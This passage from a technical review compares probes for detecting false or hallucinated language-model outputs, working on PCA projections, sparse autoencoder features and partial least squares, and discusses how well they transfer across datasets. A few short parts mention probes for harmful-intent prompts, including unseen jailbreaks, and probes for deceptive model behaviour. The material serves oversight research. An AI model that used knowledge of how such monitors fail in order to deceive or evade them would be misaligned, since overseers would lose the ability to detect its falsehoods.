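PCA finds the k-dimensional subspace that reconstructs the hidden states with the smallest squared error. An autoencoder is a neural network that is also trained to reconstruct its input. Interpretability researchers often use one kind, the sparse autoencoder, to split hidden states into features that people can understand. A detector that uses those features instead of the hidden states can miss a weak truth signal for nearly the same reason as one that uses only the top principal components, although sparsity changes which signals may be lost.

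### From PCA to sparse autoencoders

A linear autoencoder multiplies a centred hidden state h by a matrix E to get k numbers, then multiplies those by a second matrix D to get the reconstruction DEh. Training adjusts both matrices to minimise the average of |h − DEh|². Every reconstruction lies in a subspace of at most k dimensions, so the error can't be lower than that of PCA with k components. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved in 1989 that the PCA subspace is the only minimum and that all other points where the gradient is zero are saddle points, so gradient descent should not settle on a worse subspace.

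The k numbers can differ from the principal component coordinates, because D can undo any invertible change to E. But an unpenalised linear probe performs equally well on either set of numbers, so a linear autoencoder discards the same information as truncation.

A sparse autoencoder, as *Position* (2025) explains, can have more features than the hidden state has entries, but only a few of them may be nonzero for any one input. One common version computes

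f = ReLU(Eh + b) and ĥ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and b and c are constants. Training minimises the average of

|h − ĥ|² + γ Σ fᵢ,

where γ sets the price of using features. Researchers hope that each feature will then stand for a single concept. They call the average number of nonzero features per input L0.

### Faint signals and rare signals

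Suppose a concept adds a component of size a to the hidden state, along a direction at right angles to all the others. Coding it as f adds (a − f)² + γf to the loss, which is smallest at f = a − γ/2. If a is below γ/2, the best choice is f = 0, and the whole signal stays in the reconstruction error, h − ĥ. Some versions use a fixed penalty for each active feature or keep only the K largest, and these also drop faint signals, though at different thresholds.

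Whether the autoencoder codes a signal depends on how large the signal is when it is present. PCA ranks directions by variance, which also depends on how often the signal is present. With γ = 2, the autoencoder's threshold is 1. A concept of size 10 that appears in one input in 2,000 has a variance of about 0.05. A truth signal of size 0.6 that appears in half of the inputs, with a within-class standard deviation of 0.1, has a variance of 0.10 and separates the classes almost perfectly. PCA ranks truth above the rare concept, so truncation could drop the concept and keep truth. The autoencoder codes the rare concept and leaves truth in the error, because only the concept exceeds the threshold. Sparse autoencoders may therefore lose a common but faint truth signal that PCA would keep.

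A large concept can still be missed if the autoencoder has fewer features than there are concepts. Coding a concept that appears in a share p of the inputs lowers the average loss by p(a − γ/2)², so frequent concepts have an advantage. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on simulated data with known features. When the features' frequencies varied widely, four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but the best recovered only 43% of the true features and the other three 7% to 9%. The paper attributes the poor recovery to a bias towards the most frequent features. But three of the four types also recovered almost no features when all were equally common, so frequency isn't the only cause.

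The relevant frequencies are usually those in general text, because researchers train the autoencoder on it before anyone collects true and false statements. Balancing those statements increases truth's share of the variance in a PCA fitted to them, but doesn't change an autoencoder that is already trained.

### Lost, split or left out

A probe on sparse features can perform worse than a probe on the hidden state because the reconstruction lost the signal, because the autoencoder split the signal over many features, or because the probe was allowed too few features.

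The information lost in reconstruction is the closest counterpart to what truncation discards. A researcher can measure this loss by training one probe on h and another on ĥ, then comparing their accuracy. Any linear probe on ĥ computes w·ĥ = w·c + Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ), which is also a linear probe on the features, so selecting too few features does not explain lower accuracy on ĥ. Truncation removes the same subspace from every input and leaves the rest intact, whereas a sparse autoencoder can keep a direction for one input and drop it for the next, depending on which features are active.

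Feature splitting is harder to see. Suppose an autoencoder has no general feature for falsehood, but has 100 features that each mark false statements on one topic, with all topics equally common. A probe on 16 of these features has an AUROC of 0.58, because it detects 16% of the false statements and can't distinguish the rest from true ones. A probe on all 100 has an AUROC of 1, so the smaller probe is limited by having too few features. But if the training examples cover 60 topics, a probe on all 100 features has an AUROC of only 0.80 across all the topics, because the training data doesn't show that the other 40 features mark false statements. PCA also spreads a signal over several components, but a probe combines them into one direction, which may still work on a new topic.

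Features can also be hard to recognise by their directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many sparse autoencoders can reconstruct a single direction v perfectly. In the proof, two features point along cos θ v + sin θ u and cos θ v − sin θ u, where u is at right angles to v. The features activate equally, so their u components cancel. At θ = 80°, each feature has a cosine similarity of only 0.17 with v. A probe could still read the signal easily, because the activations are proportional to it. But if v were the truth direction, a researcher searching for a feature that points along it would find none.

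### Tests on 113 classification tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes trained on autoencoder features with ordinary probes on Gemma-2-9B, using up to 1,024 training examples per task and the last token's hidden state at layer 20. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the classes, then trained a logistic probe on them. Because this ranking uses the raw difference, it can miss a reliable feature with small activations, much as the difference-of-means probe underweights low-variance components.

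The alternatives were L2-penalised logistic regression on the full hidden state, unpenalised logistic regression on at most 100 principal components, and three non-linear classifiers. The L2-penalised regression had the highest test AUROC more often than any of the others, including the regression on principal components.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether feature probes would help in practice by choosing the best method for each task on validation data, first without feature probes and then with them. When feature probes were included, the procedure chose one on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUROC fell slightly. Feature probes also brought no average improvement with scarce data, unequal classes or wrong labels, and the results were similar on Llama-3.1-8B.

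Only about five of the 113 tasks concern truth in the sense used for detectors. One is to judge whether "asexual" is the correct answer to a question about binary fission. Others draw on TruthfulQA, physical common sense, general common sense and reasoning about qualitative relationships. These tasks vary in difficulty, with ordinary probes scoring 0.885 on physical common sense and 0.695 on general common sense. The main results are only indirect evidence about truth because they average over all the tasks, most of which concern subjects such as occupations, places and news categories.

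On the fake news task, a single feature reached 0.968. Its automatically generated description refers to conspiracy theories and secretive organisations, which suggests that the feature detects a subject common in fake news.

Scores rose with the number of features on almost every task, so some of the shortfall came from allowing too few features. Scores also rose with L0, which would be expected if denser autoencoders lose less in reconstruction, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

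In one clear case of splitting, a feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of at least 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, where it did not respond to the phrase at all. More generally, feature probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. On this task and one other, removing features that a language model judged irrelevant raised the AUROC by only 0.024 and 0.052, much less than it had fallen when the data changed, so reliance on irrelevant features was not the main reason for the drop.

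Gallifant and colleagues, however, reported in 2025 that feature probes beat ordinary probes on safety data when they used all features, pooled over tokens and converted to on/off values. Kantamneni and colleagues object that the ordinary probes in that comparison used only one token. In their test, pooled feature probes won 19.6% of comparisons with a last-token probe, but only 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also pool over tokens.

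Better reconstruction may not solve the problem. The same team's post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on other tasks. Across eight designs, newer autoencoders gave slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. In simulated data from *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), an autoencoder with L0 set too low had a smaller squared reconstruction error than one built from the true features, even though its own features mixed several concepts.

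### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported negative results from a test that included probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction. The label was harmful intent in a user's prompt, not truth. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, including jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's safeguards) that did not appear in training.

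Ordinary linear probes on the hidden state were nearly perfect, even on the new datasets. A single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features were enough to fit it and also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the new datasets. This weakness is consistent with feature splitting, although a probe that had picked up accidental differences between the training sets would show the same pattern.

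Probes on the reconstruction also did worse than probes on the hidden state, which is direct evidence that the reconstruction loses signal. The size of the loss is unclear, because the report describes these probes as "significantly worse" on the new datasets in its summary but "slightly worse" in general in its discussion. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed about half of the gap between feature probes and ordinary probes, so the training text explains part of that gap.

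Marks, one of the two researchers behind the early PCA plots of true and false statements, argued in reply that probes on a few features don't test whether an autoencoder is complete. He wrote that even a perfect decomposition might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. This is a fair reason not to read too much into the 20-feature result, but it doesn't affect the comparison of hidden state and reconstruction, which doesn't depend on how many features a concept should take.

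This report's closest evidence on truth is a brief mention of work by Apollo Research, in which linear probes also outperformed feature probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. Smith and colleagues did find features useful for checking data. One feature responded to question marks, and it was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts because only the harmless set contained questions. The same check could help with HaluEval and FaithDial, where a probe might be detecting who wrote a response.

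### Under 6% of which variance?

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 24,576 features of GPT-2's sixth layer and reported that individual features explain less than 6% of the variance. This means variance in the correct/incorrect label, since the highest correlation between any feature's activation and the label was 0.238, which squares to 0.057. The figure can't be compared with the 3% that Lee and colleagues give for the mean shift, which is a share of the variance of the hidden states.

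Cho and colleagues contrast the 6% with more than 35% for linear probes, but the two figures probably come from different layers. The features come from the sixth layer, while GPT-2's best probe uses the eleventh. A GPT-2 probe halfway through the network had an AUROC of 0.704, which corresponds to about 13% of the label's variance under the Gaussian formula. The best single feature therefore explains a little under half as much variance as a probe on the same layer.

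Sparsity should also produce a low figure. If half the examples are true and half are false, a feature that is active on a share p of all examples, and only on false ones, explains p/(1−p) of the label's variance. At p = 5%, that is 5.3%, even though every example that activates the feature is false. Most of the features examined were active between 1% and 10% of the time.

The study found 307 features that correlated significantly with the label and concluded that the signal is spread over many features. That is plausible, but the correlations don't show how much of the signal the autoencoder kept. Measuring that would require a probe on all the features together.

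### The error as a place to look

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recommends checking that an autoencoder's reconstruction preserves the signal a probe uses. None of the studies above trains a probe on the error vector, e = h − ĥ. The nearest attempt is a label-free score that Cho and colleagues computed from the size of a small autoencoder's error. Its AUROC was 0.53 to 0.56 on three models, against 0.76 to 0.89 for detectors trained with labels. The score doesn't measure the error's direction, however. If the errors for true and false answers are shifted equally far in opposite directions, their sizes are the same on average, but a linear probe could still separate them.

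A probe on e is harder to interpret than a probe on discarded principal components. The components that truncation keeps are uncorrelated with those it drops, but e and ĥ can be correlated. The sparsity penalty alone is enough to cause this. In the earlier example, it makes each active feature too small by γ/2, so part of that feature remains in e. A probe on e could then succeed by using signals that ĥ also contains. The gap between probes on h and on ĥ, with each probe's penalty tuned separately, is therefore a better measure of what the autoencoder lost.

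## Projections fitted with labels, and what they lose

PCA and autoencoders keep whatever helps to reconstruct the hidden state, whether or not it relates to truth. A researcher with labels can instead fit the projection to the labels, so that it can keep directions that separate true from false outputs even when they account for little of the variance. But such a projection keeps only what separated the classes in the labelled examples, and other data may separate along other directions.

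### Partial least squares and the mean shift

Partial least squares (PLS) starts with the direction along which the hidden states have the largest covariance with the label. With two classes, that direction is the mean shift. Code the label y as 1 for false examples, which make up a share π of the data, and 0 for true ones. As before, the false and true averages lie (1−π)δ and −πδ from the overall mean, and their labels are offset by 1−π and −π. Multiplying the offsets and weighting by the class shares gives

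Cov(h, y) = π(1−π)²δ + (1−π)π²δ = π(1−π)δ.

The covariance of a score w·h with the label is therefore π(1−π)(w·δ), which is largest among unit vectors when w points along δ. The algorithm in *Partial least squares discriminant analysis* (2018) finds this direction by multiplying the data matrix by the labels, without inverting a covariance matrix.

The scores that Cho and colleagues report match the derivation. For the nine models on which they tried both, a single PLS component and the plain difference of means have the same AUROC to three decimal places, from 0.719 for GPT-2 to 0.910 for Llama-3.2-3B. The two are the same detector, so the success of the plain difference is not an independent check on PLS, although Cho and colleagues cite it as evidence that PLS did not create the mean shift.

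With exact averages and covariances, one PLS component is always at least as useful for detection as the first principal component. Its Q, the measure of usefulness from the Gaussian model, is |δ|⁴/(δᵀΣδ). No direction has more variance than λ₁, so δᵀΣδ is at most λ₁|δ|², and Q is at least |δ|²/λ₁. The first principal component's Q is (v₁·δ)²/λ₁, which is at most |δ|²/λ₁. Likewise, the first k PLS components are always at least as useful as the first k principal components.

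Statisticians reached this conclusion before anyone applied it to language models. In *Partial least squares for discrimination*, Barker and Rayens (2003) argued that PLS is preferable to PCA when the aim is to separate groups. *Partial least squares discrimination with heterogeneous covariance structures* cites a later proof by Liu and Rayens that PLS has a lower misclassification probability than PCA when there are two groups.

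For its second component, PLS subtracts from each hidden state the part that the first score predicts, then finds the direction in which the remainder covaries most with the label. This adds Σδ to the directions the probe can use, and further components add Σ²δ and so on. In the earlier example with within-class covariance diag(100, 25, 1) and δ = (10, 0, 2), one PLS component gives an AUROC of 0.77. Two give 0.94, the best any linear probe can reach, because together they let the probe weight the first and third axes separately. Two principal components give 0.76.

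PLS maximizes covariance, which is correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, so it selects for high variance as well as high correlation with the response, as *Explainable Predictive Modeling for Limited Spectral Data* (2022) notes. The scale of each hidden-state entry therefore matters. On GPT-2's unscaled hidden states, the difference of means had an AUROC of 0.469, which rose to 0.719 when Cho and colleagues rescaled each entry to unit standard deviation. They attribute the low score to a few entries with very large values. For Llama-3.2-3B, rescaling raised the AUROC only from 0.904 to 0.910.

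### Discriminants that divide by the within-class scatter

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds the direction w that maximises the squared distance between the class averages relative to the scatter within the classes, (w·δ)²/(wᵀΣ_W w). The solution is w = Σ_W⁻¹δ, which is the best linear probe in the Gaussian model. However, the covariance matrix Σ_W has thousands of rows, and its sample estimate cannot be inverted when there are fewer examples than dimensions.

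Shrinkage LDA replaces the estimated matrix S_W with

(1−ρ)S_W + ρmI,

where m is the average within-class variance, I is the identity matrix and ρ lies between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0 this is ordinary LDA, and at ρ = 1 it gives the mean shift alone. Values in between keep the correction for within-class scatter but limit the weight on directions whose variance the sample may have underestimated. In the data of Lee and colleagues, this closed most of the gap between the mean shift and the full probe.

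Without enough shrinkage, LDA can do worse than the mean shift it is meant to improve. Cho and colleagues compared LDA with one PLS component on nine models, and PLS scored higher on all nine, including 0.719 against 0.549 on GPT-2 and 0.871 against 0.805 on Mistral-7B. They attribute this to differences between the covariances of the two classes. They also say LDA cannot capture a signal with several dimensions, because it yields only one direction for two classes.

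Neither explanation is convincing. A linear probe on five PLS components also uses one direction in the full space, so having a single direction is not itself a handicap. When Cho and colleagues applied LDA to eight PLS components of Qwen2-7B, it scored 0.913, slightly more than logistic regression at 0.910. Estimation error is a more likely cause. If the best possible probe on GPT-2 would score 0.80, the large-sample formula for an unpenalised discriminant with 768 dimensions and about 1,000 training examples predicts an AUROC of only about 0.59.

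*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) tests a supervised PCA probe that needs the class averages, the within-class covariance, a number of components and a ridge penalty. These can be used to maximise the spread between class averages relative to a stabilised estimate of the scatter within classes, as shrinkage LDA does. Two averages differ along only one direction, so any further components must come from variation within the classes.

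### A sweep over 11 models

Cho and colleagues measured how many PLS components a detector needs. They used 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters and the correct and incorrect answers in TruthfulQA. They kept all answers to a question in the same fold, so no question appeared in both training and test data. The table shows the AUROC of a linear probe on 1, 3, 8 and 32 components, and the number of components that worked best.

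| Model | 1 | 3 | 8 | 32 | Best size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.718 | 0.758 | 0.720 | 0.621 | 3 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.747 | 0.790 | 0.763 | 0.676 | 3 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.750 | 0.791 | 0.741 | 0.673 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.847 | 0.892 | 0.878 | 0.813 | 4 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.814 | 0.858 | 0.873 | 0.810 | 8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.817 | 0.861 | 0.830 | 0.751 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.887 | 0.917 | 0.910 | 0.881 | 5 |
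| Qwen2-7B | 0.828 | 0.892 | 0.890 | 0.843 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.860 | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.849 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.895 | 0.929 | 0.910 | 0.890 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.927 | 0.951 | 0.943 | 0.939 | 2 |

For all 11 models, probes do best with two to eight components. For nine of them, a probe on 32 components does worse than a probe on one.

PLS fits each component to the training labels, so with about 1,000 examples in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, later components increasingly fit chance correlations. A signal spread over many directions would show the same decline if the later components held more noise than signal. This casts doubt on the reasoning of Cho and colleagues, who call the decline the informative part because extra dimensions should at worst be neutral if the signal were spread out. Principal components, which do not use the labels, behave differently. In the data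 of Lee and colleagues, increasing their number from five to 100 raised the TruthfulQA score considerably.

The best number of components also doesn't measure how many truth directions there are. In the example with δ = (10, 0, 2), the classes differ only in their averages, yet PLS needs two components to reach the best score. The best number depends on the data and the procedure. When Cho and colleagues repeated the sweep on Qwen2-7B under a simpler procedure, the best number for TruthfulQA was 12 rather than five. It was five for FEVER (a set of claims to verify), three for SciQ (science questions) and two for CommonsenseQA.

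A safer reading is that a few directions chosen with labels hold most of what a probe can learn from about 1,000 examples. The difference of means alone reaches 0.72 to 0.91 on nine models. Measuring the distance to each class average in eight PLS components instead of the full space adds 0.034 to 0.081.

### Low-dimensional does not mean high-variance

These results don't show how much of the variance the useful directions hold, and the number of directions doesn't determine it. In the first Gaussian example, the whole signal lay along a single axis, but that axis held only 1.6% of the variance, so truncation to two principal components removed it.

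*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports that in LLaMA-3.1-8B, two principal components begin to separate true from false statements about cities at around layer 8. The two groups are almost linearly separable by layer 14 and stay distinct through layer 32. The separation collapses on open-domain claims. The paper concludes that coarse linear projections miss the signal, which in longer sentences competes with variation in vocabulary and syntax. Ranking directions by variance may be a more specific explanation, since a PLS projection is also linear and can have equally few dimensions. Nobody has reported PLS scores on those claims in the same setting, so this explanation is untested.

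More varied statements do not necessarily require many more dimensions. Bürger and colleagues added conjunctions, disjunctions and German translations to their affirmative and negated statements and still found only two significant components. This result also comes from label-averaged data, so it indicates how many truth directions there are, not how they would rank in an ordinary PCA.

Cho and colleagues state that PLS beats unsupervised dimension reduction on all 11 models, but they report no PCA scores in the main text or appendices. The appendices do include results for five label-free measures, including the length of the hidden state, how unusual it is compared with its neighbours and the local dimension of the data around it. These scored 0.51 to 0.62 on three models, far below the detectors trained with labels. None of the five involves training a probe on a projection, so the gap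 shows that labels help detection overall, but not whether they help in choosing the projection. The best evidence that they do is still the comparison by Lee and colleagues, in which five PLS components clearly beat five principal components.

### Label budgets and penalties

Lee and colleagues found that PLS with three components beat a full-dimensional probe when they had 200 labelled examples or fewer, but did worse than the probe when they had 500 or more. Sample size and penalty strength explain the apparent conflict between this result and the claim that two to eight dimensions are enough.

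The crossover is another example of the bias-variance tradeoff. As the number of examples grows, the signal lost by keeping only three components starts to outweigh the reduction in noise. Lee and colleagues' main datasets held 4,135 to 20,000 examples, whereas Cho and colleagues used 640 to 1,280 per dataset. That difference alone should make the smaller projection do relatively better in Cho and colleagues' study.

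The penalties differ too. In scikit-learn, the setting C is the inverse of the penalty, so a smaller C means a stronger penalty. Lee and colleagues found C = 0.001 best on all three of their datasets, while Cho and colleagues used C = 0.1, a penalty 100 times weaker. The strength of the penalty can reverse the ranking of PLS and the full probe. In Lee and colleagues' detailed results, five PLS components beat an unpenalised full probe on average but lost to a well-penalised one. PLS with few components is itself a form of regularisation, so it adds less when the full probe is already well penalised.

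One difference between the studies may inflate the full probe's score. Lee and colleagues describe their folds as stratified, which balances the classes but does not by itself keep all the answers to one question in the same fold. If one of two similar correct answers to a question was in the training set and the other was in the test set, a full-dimensional probe could score higher by memorizing the first. Lee and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

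For very small budgets, Cho and colleagues fitted PLS with eight components to Qwen2-7B and then compared two classifiers inside it:

| Labelled examples | Distance to class averages | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.638 | 0.636 |
| 25 | 0.780 | 0.785 |
| 50 | 0.827 | 0.825 |
| 100 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
| 200 | 0.893 | 0.878 |
| 400 | 0.907 | 0.894 |

A few dozen labels are enough for a useful detector, and the simpler classifier is at least as good at most sizes. Both columns use the same projection, so they don't show when a full-dimensional probe would overtake it. For GPT-2, Cho and colleagues report that 25 labels give an AUROC of 0.69, which is 90% of the full-data score. A random detector scores 0.50, so 25 labels recover about 70% of the full-data improvement over chance.

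### Mean shifts that point in different directions

A projection fitted to one dataset can discard the directions that separate true from false outputs in another. Lee and colleagues compared the mean shifts of TruthfulQA, HaluEval and FaithDial in each of their three models. The absolute cosine similarities ranged from 0.075 to 0.154 and averaged about 0.12. These values are well above the 0.013 expected from random directions in 4,000 dimensions, but the shifts are still nearly orthogonal.

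When the mean shifts of two datasets have a cosine of 0.12, projecting onto one keeps 1.4% of the squared length of the other. If the scatter were the same in every direction and the classes were 1.52 standard deviations apart, the average in these data, the AUROC on the second dataset would fall from 0.86 to about 0.55. Retraining the classifier on the projected data would not help, because the projection has removed the rest of the shift. Repairing the detector later means fitting a new projection, which requires the full hidden states.

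Lee and colleagues suggest that different kinds of hallucination occupy different directions. To support this, they split TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories and found an average cosine of 0.849 between the halves' mean shifts. This rules out sampling noise as the main reason for the low cosines between datasets. It is weaker evidence against another explanation, that the low cosines come from differences in how each dataset was made. Both halves of TruthfulQA share a format and a way of writing true and false answers, so such differences would also produce a high cosine within a dataset and a low one between datasets.

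Results on HaluEval suggest that probes may learn artefacts of the dataset. Cho and colleagues trained probes directly on HaluEval and got an AUROC of at least 0.977 on all six models they report, including the smallest GPT-2. That GPT-2 scored only 0.579 on SciQ and 0.546 on CommonsenseQA. A model that knows so little about science or common sense is unlikely to recognise nearly every false answer in HaluEval by its content, so the probe was probably detecting how the false answers were written.

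Probes trained on TruthfulQA had below-chance AUROCs of 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval. Cho and colleagues report an absolute cosine of 0.08 between the two directions and describe the problem as one of orientation. Near-orthogonality alone would predict an AUROC close to 0.5. With equal scatter in every direction, a cosine of −0.08 and a native AUROC of 0.99 would give about 0.43. An AUROC of 0.18 means that the small overlap points the wrong way and is large compared with the scatter along the probe's direction. Reversing that probe would give 0.82, but a user without labels from the new dataset could not know to reverse it.

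Probes trained on the full hidden state also have trouble transferring to other datasets. On Qwen2-7B, a full-dimensional probe trained on TruthfulQA scored 0.50 on SciQ, 0.47 on CommonsenseQA and 0.69 on FEVER. With five PLS components, the scores rose to 0.64, 0.61 and 0.79. The small projection left out some information specific to TruthfulQA, though a stronger penalty on the full probe might have done the same.

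Lee and colleagues adapted probes to new datasets, using 500 examples from each. Across six pairs of datasets on Mistral-7B, the adapted probes averaged 0.703, against 0.931 for probes trained fully on the target dataset. Adapting a probe may work less well than training a new one, although Lee and colleagues describe their result as rapid recovery. In the table above, training on 400 labels from TruthfulQA alone gave at least 0.894 on Qwen2-7B, while the probes adapted to TruthfulQA scored 0.694 and 0.716. The models and procedures differ, so a fair test would compare both approaches on the same data.

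### How far joint training repairs transfer

Cho and colleagues had more success training on several datasets at once. They trained on three of TruthfulQA, SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER and tested on the fourth. The table shows the average AUROC with SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER as test sets. For its final column, they fitted projections to each test dataset itself, with eight components instead of five.

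| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on three other datasets | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.677 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.501 | 0.538 | 0.704 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.509 | 0.561 | 0.728 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.621 | 0.729 | 0.870 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.532 | 0.848 | 0.898 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.648 | 0.799 | 0.901 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.660 | 0.905 | 0.934 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.394 | 0.806 | 0.912 |

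In the five instruction-tuned models, joint training closes between 43% and 89% of the gap between the first column and the last, so these models must share some of the signal across datasets. In the GPT-2 family, it closes at most 24%. Those models are smaller and not instruction-tuned, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and instruction tuning.

It also leaves open whether variety causes the improvement. The single-dataset probes were all trained on TruthfulQA, whose questions target misconceptions, while the joint sets always included two datasets of more ordinary questions or claims. A probe trained on SciQ alone might already do well on CommonsenseQA. Without scores for probes trained on each dataset alone, we can't separate the benefit of combining datasets from the benefit of including one that resembles the target.

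Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained full-dimensional probes on one kind of statement and tested them on others, and the choice of training source clearly affected the results. They measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for random ones. Averaged over 16 models, their own probe scored 0.963 on new statements about cities after training on cities, but only 0.624 on medicines and 0.633 on word definitions. After training on word definitions, it scored 0.896 on cities and 0.723 on medicines. They attribute the difference to the wider range of topics in the definitions.

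### Cases outside the training labels

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also included statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a model has no basis for calling true or false. They trained the supervised PCA probe and two other two-class probes on only true and false statements, and added a procedure that labels a statement "neither" when the probe does not identify a single class. The probes still often labelled the invented statements true or false with high confidence. A linear classifier trained on all three classes did much better using the same token's hidden state, so the hidden state contained the information needed to recognize these statements. The two-class probes had no examples from which to learn this information, and fitting a projection only to true and false statements does not favor keeping it.

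Omitting a model's own answers matters more, because a working detector has to judge them. In the pilot by Lee and colleagues, the mean shift from supplied pairs fell to chance on generated answers, and its cosine with the mean shift computed from those answers was only −0.095.

Cho and colleagues found a smaller drop on CommonsenseQA, where each answer is a single letter and can be scored without a judge. Their five-component detector for Qwen2-7B scored 0.957 on supplied answers and 0.688 on the model's own answers. They also generated free-form answers to 300 TruthfulQA questions but reported no score because their two automatic judges agreed too little.

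The drop may occur because a detector trained on supplied answers partly learns whether an answer matches the one the model would have given. This works well on supplied answers if the model is usually right, but it fails on the model's own errors because the model gave those answers itself. A researcher could test this by fitting one projection to supplied pairs and another to generated answers with checked labels, then comparing the two on the same new answers.
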